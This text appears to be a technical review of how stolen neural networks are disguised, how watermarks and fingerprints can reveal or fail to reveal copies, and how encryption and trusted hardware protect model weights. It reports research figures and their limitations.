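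Yan and colleagues also considered how an owner might remove the dummy neurons. General methods for detecting unusual neurons found dummy neurons with zero weights much more often than those made by splitting a neuron. An owner who knows how the attack works can do better by starting at the first layer, where the duplicates still have proportional incoming weights. The owner rescales every neuron's incoming weights to the same length, then merges neurons whose incoming weights match and adds up their outgoing weights. In the example, C and D would merge into a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, so the owner can delete it. Repeating this layer by layer removes all the dummy neurons.

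The owner still couldn't read the messages. The adjusted error rates ranged from 51.79% to 62.37%, which corresponds to raw rates of about 38% for Lottery and 45% to 53% for the others. The cleaned network has the right neurons, but the attack has shuffled them and the owner doesn't know their original scale. Yan and colleagues expected that an owner with the original model could recover the scale and order by comparing the two networks, but they didn't test this.

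### Mixing neurons and adding noise

*DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues, 2024) changed the marked layer itself. Its basic attack replaces an ordinary layer with two. The first multiplies the original layer's weight matrix by a random matrix H, and the second multiplies the result by a matrix that reverses H.

In the two-neuron network, A's incoming weights are (2, −1) and B's are (1, 2), so when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both sums are 5 before the biases. The thief could replace B's incoming weights with the sum of A's and B's, which is (3, 1). The first new layer then gives 5 and 10. The second new layer keeps the 5 and subtracts it from the 10, which restores the original sums of 5 and 5, and then adds the biases. This goes further than reordering and rescaling, because the stored weights for B now mix two neurons. The thief can also choose an H that makes the layer wider. For convolutional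 layers, the basic attack surrounds each filter with a border of zeros.

The researchers tested eight watermarking schemes on a small digit classifier and ten on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with some schemes in both sets. The basic attack left the classifiers' accuracy unchanged. In 11 of the 18 tests, the owner's software could not extract any message, and in the other seven it got at most 51.2% of the bits right.

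Pegoraro and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who examines the whole network can undo the basic attack. The two new layers have no activation function between them, so the owner can multiply them together to recover the original weights exactly. This is a better recovery than removing dummy neurons because it restores the weights' original order and scale. Stripping the zeros from a convolutional filter works just as well.

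The advanced attack prevents this by changing the function slightly. It merges the second new layer with the next layer of the network, skipping the activation function between them, and adds random noise to the filters' borders. Across the 18 tests, accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.7 percentage points, and the owner never read more than 48.1% of the watermark's bits correctly. To limit the loss of accuracy, the thief can apply the noise only to layers that seem to carry a mark. The researchers found these layers by analysing the frequencies in each layer's weights, which fluctuated less in marked layers.

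An owner who has the original weights could also try to calculate H by comparing them with the thief's. Pegoraro and colleagues suggest that the thief could add more layers to disrupt this calculation, but their experiments don't include such an owner.

### Recovering the original network

In March 2026, Jiang and colleagues published CANON, a tool for undoing the attack with dummy neurons. It relies on the fact that every added neuron must leave the output unchanged in all the later layers that use it. In a modern image network, several later layers may use a layer's output, or the network may add it to another branch's output, so the thief has to make the cancellation work everywhere.

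CANON runs the suspect network on a set of test inputs and records how strongly each channel responds. It groups channels that switch on and off for the same inputs, then looks within each group for channels whose responses are always in the same ratio. In the rescaled-duplicate example, D always responds twice as strongly as C. Their combined outgoing weight is 3 + 2·(−1.5) = 0, so CANON deletes both neurons, provided the combined weight is also zero in every other layer that receives their output. For the split neuron, the two copies of A respond equally and their outgoing weights sum to 7 − 2 = 5, so CANON merges them back into one neuron. It then rewrites all the later layers to match, including those on the other side of a branch.

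The researchers tested CANON on the same nine watermarks in four convolutional networks: ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet. They strengthened the attack by applying it consistently across branches, and in some tests they mixed the three constructions. They also reordered the channels and rescaled them by factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Neither the attack nor the recovery changed the networks' accuracy. CANON usually took around ten seconds, and in most cases less than a minute. It made no structural changes to watermarked networks that had not been attacked.

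The paper reports that recovery restored the watermark's score to its pre-attack level in every test, which for most schemes meant that every watermark bit was correct.

The main experiments used MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. Jiang and colleagues argue that the data matter little because CANON looks for structural redundancy, and a further test of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 gave the same result. A more important limitation is that CANON doesn't carry its corrections through attention layers, which mix channels. Language models are built around attention, so these results provide little evidence about them.

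### Where the full recovery comes from

The reported success depends on a comparison with the clean, watermarked model from before the attack. CANON pairs each channel in the recovered layer with the closest channel in this reference, allowing for changes in order and scale. If every pair matches within a small tolerance, the paper counts the network as recovered. It then reports watermark scores identical to those of the clean model. In effect, the owner reads the watermark from weights that have been put back in order using the reference.

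The paper also gives a fallback score in parentheses, which the owner's software gets by reading the cleaned network directly when the comparison isn't available or fails. The results below are for ResNet-18 after the attack with cancelling groups. A score of 1 means that every bit is correct, and guessing would give about 0.5. The last column comes from a supplementary test in which the thief didn't deliberately reorder or rescale the channels.

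| Scheme | After the attack | Reported recovery | Fallback score | Fallback score without reordering or rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Greedy Residuals | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DeepSigns | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| DeepIPR | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| RIGA | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the main tests, the fallback scores of eight of the nine schemes stayed near 0.5. Jiang and colleagues write that these scores are typically better than the scores after the attack, but for most schemes the differences go in both directions and appear to be due to chance. An owner relying on the fallback score alone would have no usable evidence from those eight watermarks.

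The last column suggests that CANON removes the dummy neurons but can't recover the original order and scale from the attacked network alone. When the thief has only added cancelling groups, the messages of several schemes become readable again. Splitting neurons causes more trouble even without deliberate reordering, and in that case the fallback score for the scheme of Uchida and colleagues was 0.58. The supplementary figures need some caution, because the scores after the attack are identical to those in the main tests even though the attacks were different.

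RIGA is the exception, with fallback scores between 0.90 and 0.99 in the main tests. Its trained reader may tolerate changes in order and scale. It may also produce the owner's message too readily, and the paper doesn't report whether it would extract the same message from a network that was never watermarked. Until someone checks this, RIGA's high scores are weak evidence of ownership.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. An owner can remove dummy neurons without the original model, but needs the original to read the message in most of these schemes. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* uses inputs that reveal neuron order, which might supply some of the information that CANON otherwise needs from the original. The alignment method was tested against reordering, and nobody seems to have combined it with CANON.

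### Whether the owner still needs the watermark

Most owners would have the reference, because they trained the model. They already have to keep a secret matrix or passport to check a watermark, and keeping the marked model as well takes only extra storage. An owner who puts a different mark in each customer's copy would need to keep every version, or at least every version of the marked layer.

Yan and colleagues nevertheless describe checking without the original model as common in watermarking protocols. An owner may prefer this partly to avoid handing a valuable model to a court's expert or a competitor's lawyers. CANON reduces this exposure by comparing only the marked layers, but the owner still has to reveal some real weights.

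If the comparison succeeds, it is very strong evidence of copying. In the ResNet-18 tests that the paper details, every channel in the marked layers matched the reference with a relative error of 0.0000. Two companies that trained their networks separately would not get hundreds of matching filters by chance. Reading the watermark afterwards adds little, since the owner has already shown that one network came from the other. It also helps the owner that the thief preserved the network's function. The stolen model gives the same answers as the original, up to rounding.

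A match doesn't show who copied whom, though, so a thief could claim that the owner's reference is the copy. A watermark helps if the owner can prove that the secret key and message existed before the dispute, but a dated deposit of the model would serve the same purpose. The watermark is more useful when the thief has also altered the model enough to prevent an exact match.

Fine-tuning after the attack is an obvious way to do this, but CANON's experiments don't include it. Two copies of a split neuron have different outgoing weights, so further training would usually change them differently. The ratio between their responses would then no longer be constant, and CANON might fail to merge them. An owner with the reference could still look for the closest match to each original channel, much as the attackers in the previous section matched scrambled columns to a public base model. Since the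 mark of Uchida and colleagues survives fine-tuning, the owner might then be able to read it from the matched channels, but this needs testing.

CANON was also not tested against DeepEclipse. CANON's search for channels with proportional responses would probably miss a layer that mixes several neurons. Multiplying the two new layers would undo the basic version of DeepEclipse, but the advanced version leaves no such pair.

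### What this means for owners who obfuscate

These attacks make structural obfuscation look like a better defence than it is. Dummy neurons defeat most white-box watermarks because the owner's software needs each number in its original place and at its original scale, but a thief can use a disguised model without either. If an app developer adds cancelling groups and split neurons to protect a network, a thief can also use CANON's method to remove them and get a compact working copy.

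Much of the obfuscation can be reversed because it preserves the network's function exactly. Added neurons have to cancel out or add up to the original, and a matrix that mixes neurons has to be matched by another that separates them. Anyone with the whole network can look for these relations. The developer can hide them by adding noise, as DeepEclipse's advanced attack does, but this lowers accuracy. A thief who got the model for free may accept a loss of two or three percentage points, while a company selling the model has more reason to object.

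## Experiments on fingerprints and behaviour-based watermarks

A thief can scramble a message stored in the weights because the owner can read it only if each weight is in its original place. A black-box watermark avoids this weakness because the owner only sends secret inputs, called triggers, to a suspect model and counts how many planted answers it returns.

Reordering neurons, rescaling weights and adding dummy neurons can't remove a behaviour-based mark, because they leave every answer unchanged. The thief has to change some answers by fine-tuning the model, pruning it (deleting weights), merging it with another model, filtering its inputs and outputs, or distilling it into a new model.

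### How many matches are enough

Suppose an image classifier has ten classes, and the owner picks 100 trigger images and draws a label for each at random. An unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, so it should match about ten. The probability of at least k matches is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(100, i) · 0.1^i · 0.9^(100−i), summed from i = k to 100

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of 100.

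| Matches out of 100 | Probability for an unrelated model |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 55% |
| 19 or more | 0.46% |
| 28 or more | about 1 in 2.9 million |

If the owner insists on 28 matches, the thief has to spoil at least 73 of the 100 answers to escape.

The result depends on the one-in-ten assumption. If the owner labelled every trigger "cat", and unrelated models also labelled a fifth of them "cat", an unrelated model would match 28 or more triggers about 3.4% of the time. Owners therefore need to test their triggers on unrelated models first. They also need a stricter threshold if they check many models, since a test with a 3% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 30 out of 1,000 unrelated models.

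For a language model, the planted answer can be a phrase that almost no other model would produce, so a few matches may be strong evidence.

### A thief who controls the service

In 2022, Lukas and colleagues built a toolkit for testing whether watermarks in image classifiers resist removal. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the toolkit covered only early schemes. Later studies have focused on language models and on attackers who know how the marking works.

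*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) tests ten black-box schemes against a thief who offers a stolen model as an online service. The thief knows the method but not the secret triggers, and the owner can only query the model. Most of the schemes mark the model by changing its weights, so they are watermarks in the sense used here, although the paper calls them all fingerprints.

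The attacks depend on how the scheme works. Many schemes train the model to give an exact answer, which makes the model assign that answer an unusually high probability. The thief's software detects this and blocks the most likely words at the start of the reply. Other schemes search for a string that triggers an odd response from the model. The string usually looks like gibberish, so the thief's service can use a small language model to score how unnatural each query is and refuse the most unnatural ones. One scheme plants a statistical preference for certain words, which the thief estimates by comparing the stolen model's word probabilities with another model's.

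For eight of the ten schemes, every trigger failed, so the owner had no matches to use as evidence. The attack on one of these eight reduced the model's average performance on four standard tests by less than 5%. The failure rate was 94% for EditMF and 65% for the scheme with the statistical preference, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the attacks completely bypass all ten is too strong. In a model with 128 triggers, a 94% failure rate would leave about eight matches, which could be enough evidence if no unrelated model would give those answers.

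Owners can't easily fix the problem by making the model less certain of its planted answers, because fine-tuning then erases those answers more easily, as Nasery and colleagues point out. However, the thief must control the service, because if they publish the stolen weights, anyone can query the model without the filters.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports better results for its own scheme, LLMPrint, which tests a model for small preferences between pairs of words. An attacker who knew the secret prompts and word pairs could retrain the model to escape detection completely. An attacker who knew only the general method had to retrain it on 300 invented pairs, and nearly all the stolen copies remained detectable. However, LLMPrint finds its prompts with the same kind of search that produces gibberish, so a service that filters unnatural queries might evade detection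 better than one that retrains the model.

### Fingerprints that survive reordering and scaling

An owner who can read a suspect model's weights can compare quantities that structural obfuscation does not change. In language models, the most useful of these come from attention, the step that sets how much each word draws on the others. Attention multiplies one word's vector by a query matrix, W_Q, and another word's vector by a key matrix, W_K, then takes the dot product of the two results to get a score.

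If a query weight is 2 and a key weight is 3, their contribution to the score depends on their product, 6. A thief can change the weights to 10 and 0.6 without changing the product. For whole tables, the thief can multiply W_Q by any invertible table C and W_K by the matching inverse. This leaves the combined table W_Q W_Kᵀ unchanged, where T means swapping rows and columns.

Reordering the model's channels rearranges the combined table but leaves its singular values unchanged. These numbers measure how strongly a table stretches its inputs in different directions. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from the largest singular values, and a similar set of numbers called eigenvalues, in a model's first eight layers. On OPT-1.3B, a small language model, reordering moved the fingerprint by 0.0049 and multiplying by random tables moved it by at most 0.0259, both well below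 24, the threshold for calling two models unrelated.

Two older fingerprints use related ideas. HuRef combines weight tables from the attention and feed-forward layers into products that reordering and multiplication don't change. REEF gives both models the same texts and compares which texts each model represents similarly. This comparison doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. According to Zhang and colleagues, who propose a rival method, both fingerprints withstand reordering and multiplication, but only REEF also withstands pruning. An earlier version of HuRef, which compares the directions of the weights themselves, fails against all three.

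The comparison doesn't include dummy neurons, which shouldn't affect SELF if the thief adds them outside the attention layers. They should also cancel out of HuRef's products, because the products of a cancelling group's incoming and outgoing weights sum to zero.

Another exact change could disrupt the fingerprint more. Before attention reads its input, a language model normalises it and multiplies each channel by a stored factor. If that factor is 1 and the two weights are 2 and 3, a thief can halve the factor and double both weights. The score stays the same, since (0.5 · 4) · (0.5 · 6) = 6, but the product of the stored weights rises from 6 to 24. SELF scales its lists to a standard length, which would cancel a uniform change but not one that varies between channels. The experiments don't include this attack. An examiner who expected it could multiply the factors back into the weights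 before taking the fingerprint.

### How often fingerprints find a modified copy

Most thieves will change a stolen model in ordinary ways, such as fine-tuning it for a new purpose. *SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fingerprinting methods on 149 models descended from seven base models. The table shows six of them. AUC is the chance that a real derivative scores higher than an unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

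| Method | What the owner compares | Derivatives found at 1% false positives | AUC after fine-tuning | AUC after merging | AUC after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights | 99.2% | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | Products of weight tables | 94.3% | 0.984 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| REEF | Internal activations | 63.4% | 0.843 | 0.936 | 0.851 |
| MET | Answers to ordinary prompts | 35.6% | 0.505 | 0.568 | 0.589 |
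| LLMmap | Answers to chosen prompts | 25.3% | 0.535 | 0.579 | 0.551 |
| TRAP | Answers to optimised prompts | 22.7% | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.743 |

An owner who can read the weights is very likely to recognise a modified copy, while one who can only query the model would miss about two thirds or more of such copies. PDF's first place may be misleading, because the benchmark's attackers rewrote queries and added noise to outputs but didn't disguise the weights. A thief can change the spread of the query and key weights without changing any answer by multiplying the query weights in each layer by some factor and dividing the key weights by the same factor, with a different factor for each layer.

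Heavier changes can also weaken the better methods. HuRef's similarity score fell to about 0.25 for some derivatives of Llama 2, a public language model from Meta, that were trained further on 500 billion or more words and word fragments. REEF's score for the same models stayed above 0.99. For a version of Llama 2 pruned from 7 billion to 1.3 billion weights, SELF gave a distance of 23.25, only just below its threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold partly because it gave the best accuracy on the benchmark they report, so SELF may be somewhat less accurate on new models. All three methods missed the connection when a merged model contained only a very small share of another model's weights.

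*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by the internal direction associated with refusing a request. In tests on 76 derivatives of seven base models, this fingerprint survived quantization, fine-tuning and merging, but pruning and distillation weakened it considerably.

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) narrows the gap for owners without access to the suspect model's weights. The paper notes that a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies. Its method, TOPF, sends the suspect about 20 prompts, feeds the replies to the owner's model and three unrelated ones, and records the probability each model assigns to each successive word. The owner's model should assign higher probabilities to a stolen copy's replies than the other three do, and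 a small trained network turns the pattern into a score.

| Original model | Copies TOPF found | Copies HuRef found | Copies REEF found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.2% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 90.3% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

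All these rates allow 3% false positives. Some probably come from only a few models, since 91.7% is 11 out of 12, so small differences mean little. TOPF clearly did poorly on Llama-3.1-8B, where TRAP did better, with 73.7%. Merging weakened TOPF's signal most, because the merged model's word choices reflect several parent models.

Yang and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to TOPF for later work. An obvious attack is to have a second model paraphrase every reply, which replaces the words that TOPF scores. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work in which paraphrasing hid a model's identity from black-box tests. Paraphrasing takes extra computing, and the thief needs a model that can do it without spoiling the replies.

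### Evidence from someone who isn't the owner

The calculation for 100 triggers assumes that the owner fixed the inputs and labels before seeing the suspect model's outputs. Otherwise, a false claimant can get 100 matches from any model by sending it 100 strange images, recording the outputs and presenting them as planted labels.

Forging a mark in the weights can be just as simple. In the previous section's example, the owner multiplied the numbers (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) by a secret matrix and read the message 10. A forger who wants to read 01 only has to swap the matrix's two rows. For longer messages, a computer can adjust a made-up matrix until it gives the desired message, without changing the model.

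Fingerprints that depend on test inputs have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues searched for text that would make HuRef rate Llama2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B as similar. After 100 rounds, small changes to the text had raised the similarity from 28% to 95%. They also found that REEF's score for unrelated models varied from about 0.2 to 0.68 depending on the texts, and argue that a dishonest accuser could choose the most favourable set. That risk seems smaller, because the real derivatives in their tables all scored above 0.92. A court could largely prevent both kinds of manipulation by having a neutral expert choose the texts and setting the threshold in advance.

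Owners can protect their evidence by registering it early. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and finding a different file with the same string is practically impossible. The owner can hash the list of triggers and answers, then have a trusted service sign the hash with the date. The signed hash later proves that the list existed on that date, without revealing it beforehand. Because a thief can filter out any trigger that becomes public, the owner can also hash each trigger separately, adding random text so that nobody can guess the trigger from its hash. The owner can then reveal a few triggers and keep the rest secret.

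A timestamp doesn't prove who trained the model. If the real owner registers nothing, a thief can register first. A claimant could also prepare inputs that fool many models in the same way, register them, and wait for someone to release a model that gives the expected answers. Zhang and colleagues warn about such inputs. The best protection is to show that unrelated models don't give the expected answers.

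Hashing can also stop a claimant from choosing the answers. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) describes a scheme that links several queries together and uses a hash to select the response to each. The claimant can't make the answers fit a model they have already seen, but in the ten-class example they could keep altering one character of the list, getting a new set of labels and counting the matches again. A computer could quickly make the three million or so attempts needed to find a list with 28 matches. The threshold therefore has to be much stricter to rule out forgery than to rule out coincidence.

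*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2026) applies this idea to marks in the weights. Its scheme, NeuralMark, hashes the owner's secret key into a 256-bit message. The same bits then select which weights carry the message, keeping a weight where the bit is 1 and skipping it where the bit is 0. Any change to the key changes both the message and the selected weights, so a forger can't improve a false key little by little. An owner needs at least 227 of the 256 bits to be correct, and Yao, Song and Jin calculate that a forged key has less than a 1 in 2^128 chance of reaching that number.

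| Scheme | How the researchers made the forgeries | Bits that matched, CIFAR-10 | Bits that matched, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Adjusted a false key to fit | 100% | 100% |
| VoteMark | Adjusted a false key to fit | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy Residuals | Tried 10 random messages | 50.70% | 52.85% |
| NeuralMark | Tried 10 random messages | 48.56% | 49.41% |

The comparison is uneven because NeuralMark was tested only against random forgeries. The NeuralMark paper argues that nobody could adjust a key through a hash function, which is reasonable, but the experiment did not test this.

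A thief might instead write a second mark over the owner's. When Yao and colleagues did this at 1,000 times the original strength, the owner could still read all of NeuralMark's message, but only 53.9% of the bits with the scheme of Uchida and colleagues. If both marks survive, only the owner can produce an earlier model that contains just one of them.

However, NeuralMark selects weights by their position, and its experiments don't include a thief who reorders or rescales neurons. Reordering would make the owner's filter pick the wrong weights, so the scheme probably has the same weakness as the other white-box marks.

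### Copies made by distillation

In distillation, the thief needs only the model's answers, so hiding the weights doesn't help. The surrogate's weights don't come from the owner's model, so comparing weights may identify a different ancestor. The AI company DeepSeek trained several small Qwen and Llama models on the answers of its large model R1. SELF measures distances of 3.4 to 4.8 between three of these students and the Qwen and Llama models they started from. These distances correctly show where the students' weights came from, but they give no evidence that R1 was the teacher.

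The same problem affects the benchmark of Shao and colleagues, which counts a model as derived only if it has inherited a substantial share of the original's weights. HuRef's AUC of 1.000 for distilled models in that benchmark therefore doesn't show that HuRef can detect when a model has learned from another model's answers. The black-box methods scored between 0.515 and 0.567 on the same models, close to guessing.

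The student probably won't learn the planted responses to ordinary triggers either. The thief collects answers to normal questions, so the student never sees the strange images or phrases that produce those responses. In the ten-class example, the student would give the planted response to about ten of the 100 triggers, as any unrelated model would.

Owners who want to detect distillation therefore mark all the answers. One common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into green and red words, with the division changing as the text goes on. The model slightly favours green words, and a student trained on its answers may learn the same preference. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tests for this by measuring how much probability the suspect gives to green words, then calculating how likely the result would be if the suspect had nothing to do with the key. It uses Hoeffding's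 inequality, which for n independent choices gives

p ≤ e^(−2nt²)

where t is how far the green share exceeds its expected value. If half the words should be green and 55% of 2,000 words are, the bound is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Real text is less tidy because neighbouring words depend on each other.

*MarkTune* (2025) tested whether such a preference survives distillation. The teacher was a marked Llama2-7B, and the student was an unmarked copy trained for 5,000 steps on ordinary web text. The student inherited much of the mark without any loss of quality. But it learned from the teacher's full word probabilities, while a thief often sees only the chosen words. It also had the same architecture as its teacher, and the experiment didn't include the smaller students that many thieves would want.

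*Watermark Basins* (2026) later covered a wider range of students. It used 24 architectures with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights, and trained 50 students for each. It also compared 100 marked students with 6,500 cases that should show no mark. That is enough cases to measure false-positive rates well below 1%, which an owner would need before accusing a competitor.

A thief who suspects a watermark can paraphrase the collected answers before training on them. According to *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026), this can remove preferences for particular words while keeping the knowledge the thief wants. The paper proposes marking the model's behaviour instead, for example by having it end some replies with a follow-up question. A paraphrase would normally keep the question, and the student model might learn the habit. But the questions are visible to users, so a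 thief who noticed the pattern could delete them before training. Many unrelated models also ask follow-up questions, so it is especially important to measure how often the test would accuse an innocent developer.

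## Measurements of encryption, trusted hardware and key-locked models

Watermarks and fingerprints can help an owner only after a model is stolen. The most familiar way to prevent theft is to encrypt the model file. An encryption algorithm, usually AES, turns the file into what looks like random data, and only someone with the secret key can turn it back.

Unlike obfuscation, encryption still works when the attacker knows the method. Its security depends on the key and on the assumption that no attack is much faster than trying every possible key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A renamed and rearranged network has no such key, and ModelObfuscator's obfuscation lost most of its effect once someone wrote a tool to counter it. A processor can run an obfuscated network directly, but it must decrypt an encrypted one first.

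### The file in storage, in transit and in use

If a company sends an encrypted language model to a customer's phone, someone who intercepts the download or copies the file from the phone's storage gets nothing useful. The protection adds little delay. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *TZ-LLM* that decrypting 8 GB of weights added 0.9 seconds on a small Arm computer.

When the app starts, it needs the key and enough memory for the decrypted weights. The company can put the key in the app, send it from a server, or keep it in a secure part of the processor. A server can withhold the key from a suspicious device. But a tool like ModelXtractor can copy the decrypted weights from the phone's ordinary memory, however long the key is.

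Some obfuscation tools can leave a model equally exposed. OpenMLSys describes an option that speeds up execution by restoring the original network in memory before running it. The obfuscation then protects the model only in storage and in transit, where encryption would protect it better.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the secret key is 7. To encrypt 3, the user multiplies it by 100, then adds 12 × 7, where 12 is a randomly chosen number, and a small error of 2. The result is 300 + 84 + 2 = 386, and the encrypted number is the pair (12, 386).

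A server can multiply both parts by a weight of 5, which gives (60, 1930), without learning that the original number was 3. The user subtracts 60 × 7 from 1930, gets 1510, divides by 100 and rounds to 15, the right answer. Real schemes use long lists of very large numbers, and their security depends on the difficulty of versions of the learning with errors problem.

The error in this example grew from 2 to 10. After enough multiplications, the error would make the answer wrong, so the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers from time to time, which is slow. The server can only add and multiply encrypted numbers, so designers have to replace steps such as the softmax in attention with approximations.

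Secure multi-party computation splits each number between several computers. If the input is 3, one computer might hold 10 and the other −7. To multiply by 2, each doubles its own share, and the results, 20 and −14, still add up to 6. ReLU is harder because applying it to each share separately would give 20 and 0, which add up to 20 instead of 6. The computers therefore have to exchange messages for every ReLU step.

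Multiplying by the weights normally takes most of the time when running a network, but under encryption the activation functions and similar steps take most of it.

### What cryptographic computing hides, and how slow it is

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use these methods to run transformers, the type of network behind language models. In 49 of them, the cryptography protects both the user's input and the owner's weights. The architecture, the sizes of the weight tables and the input length usually stay visible.

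The table gives the time per token (a word or part of a word) for four of these systems. The last column contains projections, because no system with full cryptographic protection had run a conventional model with more than 13 billion weights.

| System | Method | Published time per token, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected time per token, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two computers, with secret material prepared by a third | 23 to 38 seconds | About 2 minutes |
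| PUMA | Three computers | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two computers, with some homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption, 32 queries at once | 52 seconds | About 7.6 minutes |

An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token, so these methods are between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. SIGMA's time also excludes preparation, when the computers would need to receive about 1.4 terabytes of secret material for a model of this size. Sending it would take about 20 minutes over a fast local network. NEXUS would take about 4 hours per token for a single query.

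Readers can't use the table to rank the four systems, because the systems make different assumptions about hardware, networks and trust. Among all 62 systems, Das and colleagues found only one pair with directly comparable published results. Forty of the 62 use approximations and 14 modify the network, so a customer may get slightly different answers from those of the original model. Fifty-five assume that every party follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives.

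Memory is another obstacle. According to *AEGIS* (2026), the weights and encrypted data quickly outgrow a single graphics chip as the input gets longer.

Specialised designs can be much faster. *CipherGenome* (2026) reports 5.03 seconds for a genetic sequence of 1,024 tokens, using two H100 graphics chips and weights rounded to 8 bits. The same type of model took 1.33 seconds without encryption.

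Homomorphic encryption alone can't protect a model that customers run offline. If a customer's device computed with encrypted weights, the answers would be encrypted too, and the key that decrypts the answers would also decrypt the weights. The owner would have to keep the key and decrypt every answer. In practice, the model usually stays on the owner's server, where customers already can't access its weights, so the encryption mainly keeps the user's data private.

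Homomorphic inference can make a model's weights less safe. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system that took 1.86 hours to process one input of 103 tokens. The user's computer does part of the computation between segments of the network, so a determined user could recover each segment's weights by ordinary regression. A standard service that returned only the final answer would reveal less about the model.

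### Running a whole model inside a phone's TEE

A TEE lets the owner decrypt the weights on the customer's device without exposing them to the customer. The slowdowns reported for whole models inside TEEs, such as the 112-fold figure in *LoRO*, arose largely because the models had to run on an ordinary processor. TZ-LLM, a system for Arm's TrustZone, lets the TEE use the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for running neural networks.

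On the researchers' board, which has a phone-class processor, an 8-billion-weight Llama model took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt without the NPU. Using the NPU made this step 12.5 times faster. The phone's other apps also need the NPU, so TZ-LLM leaves most of the NPU's control software outside the TEE and puts only a small driver inside to run the protected jobs.

The other problem is memory. The Llama model needs about 8 GB for its weights, and phones have at most 24 GB. If the TEE reserved 8 GB permanently, other apps would run short. But if it reserves it only when the user asks a question, the first token can arrive 11.6 seconds later, because the TEE has to start its software, clear a continuous stretch of memory, load the weights and decrypt them.

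TZ-LLM hides most of this delay by loading and decrypting later layers while it computes the earlier ones, which is possible because a network always uses its layers in the same order. The system can also keep some early layers in secure memory between questions if the phone has room.

The first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average than with a similarly optimised model outside the TEE, depending on the model and task. After that, the model produced text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These slowdowns are small enough to weaken the case for scrambling weights and sending them to an unprotected chip. An app developer couldn't easily adopt TZ-LLM without help, though, because it requires changes to the phone's operating system and secure software.

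Wang, Shi and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks and physical attacks on the phone's memory. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who could read the memory chips directly would find the decrypted weights.

### Confidential computing on servers

On servers, a TEE can protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to keep the company that runs the server from reading it. Nvidia's recent graphics chips extend this protection to models running on them.

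Memory is much less of a limit here than on a phone. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek (2025) ran complete Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights inside Intel's TEEs, without a graphics chip. Intel has also raised the limit of SGX, its older TEE, from 512 MB of encrypted memory to 1 TB by adopting a simpler form of memory encryption, which has since become a serious weakness.

| Study | Graphics chip | Cost of confidential mode |
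|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | Nvidia H100 | 4% to 8% less output |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Nvidia H100 | 15.0% to 17.5% less output, first token 21.8% to 27.8% later |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Nvidia B200 | 1% to 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | Nvidia B200 | 30% to 40% less output |

The second row comes from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports larger gaps than the table, 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the loss by the confidential system's output. The table divides by the ordinary system's output, which is more common.

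Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the software matters so much because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the main processor sends to the graphics chip. The chip itself calculates at its normal speed. In their test program, producing one token took 181 instructions, and confidential mode raised the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When they recorded the instructions in advance and sent them as a single batch, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

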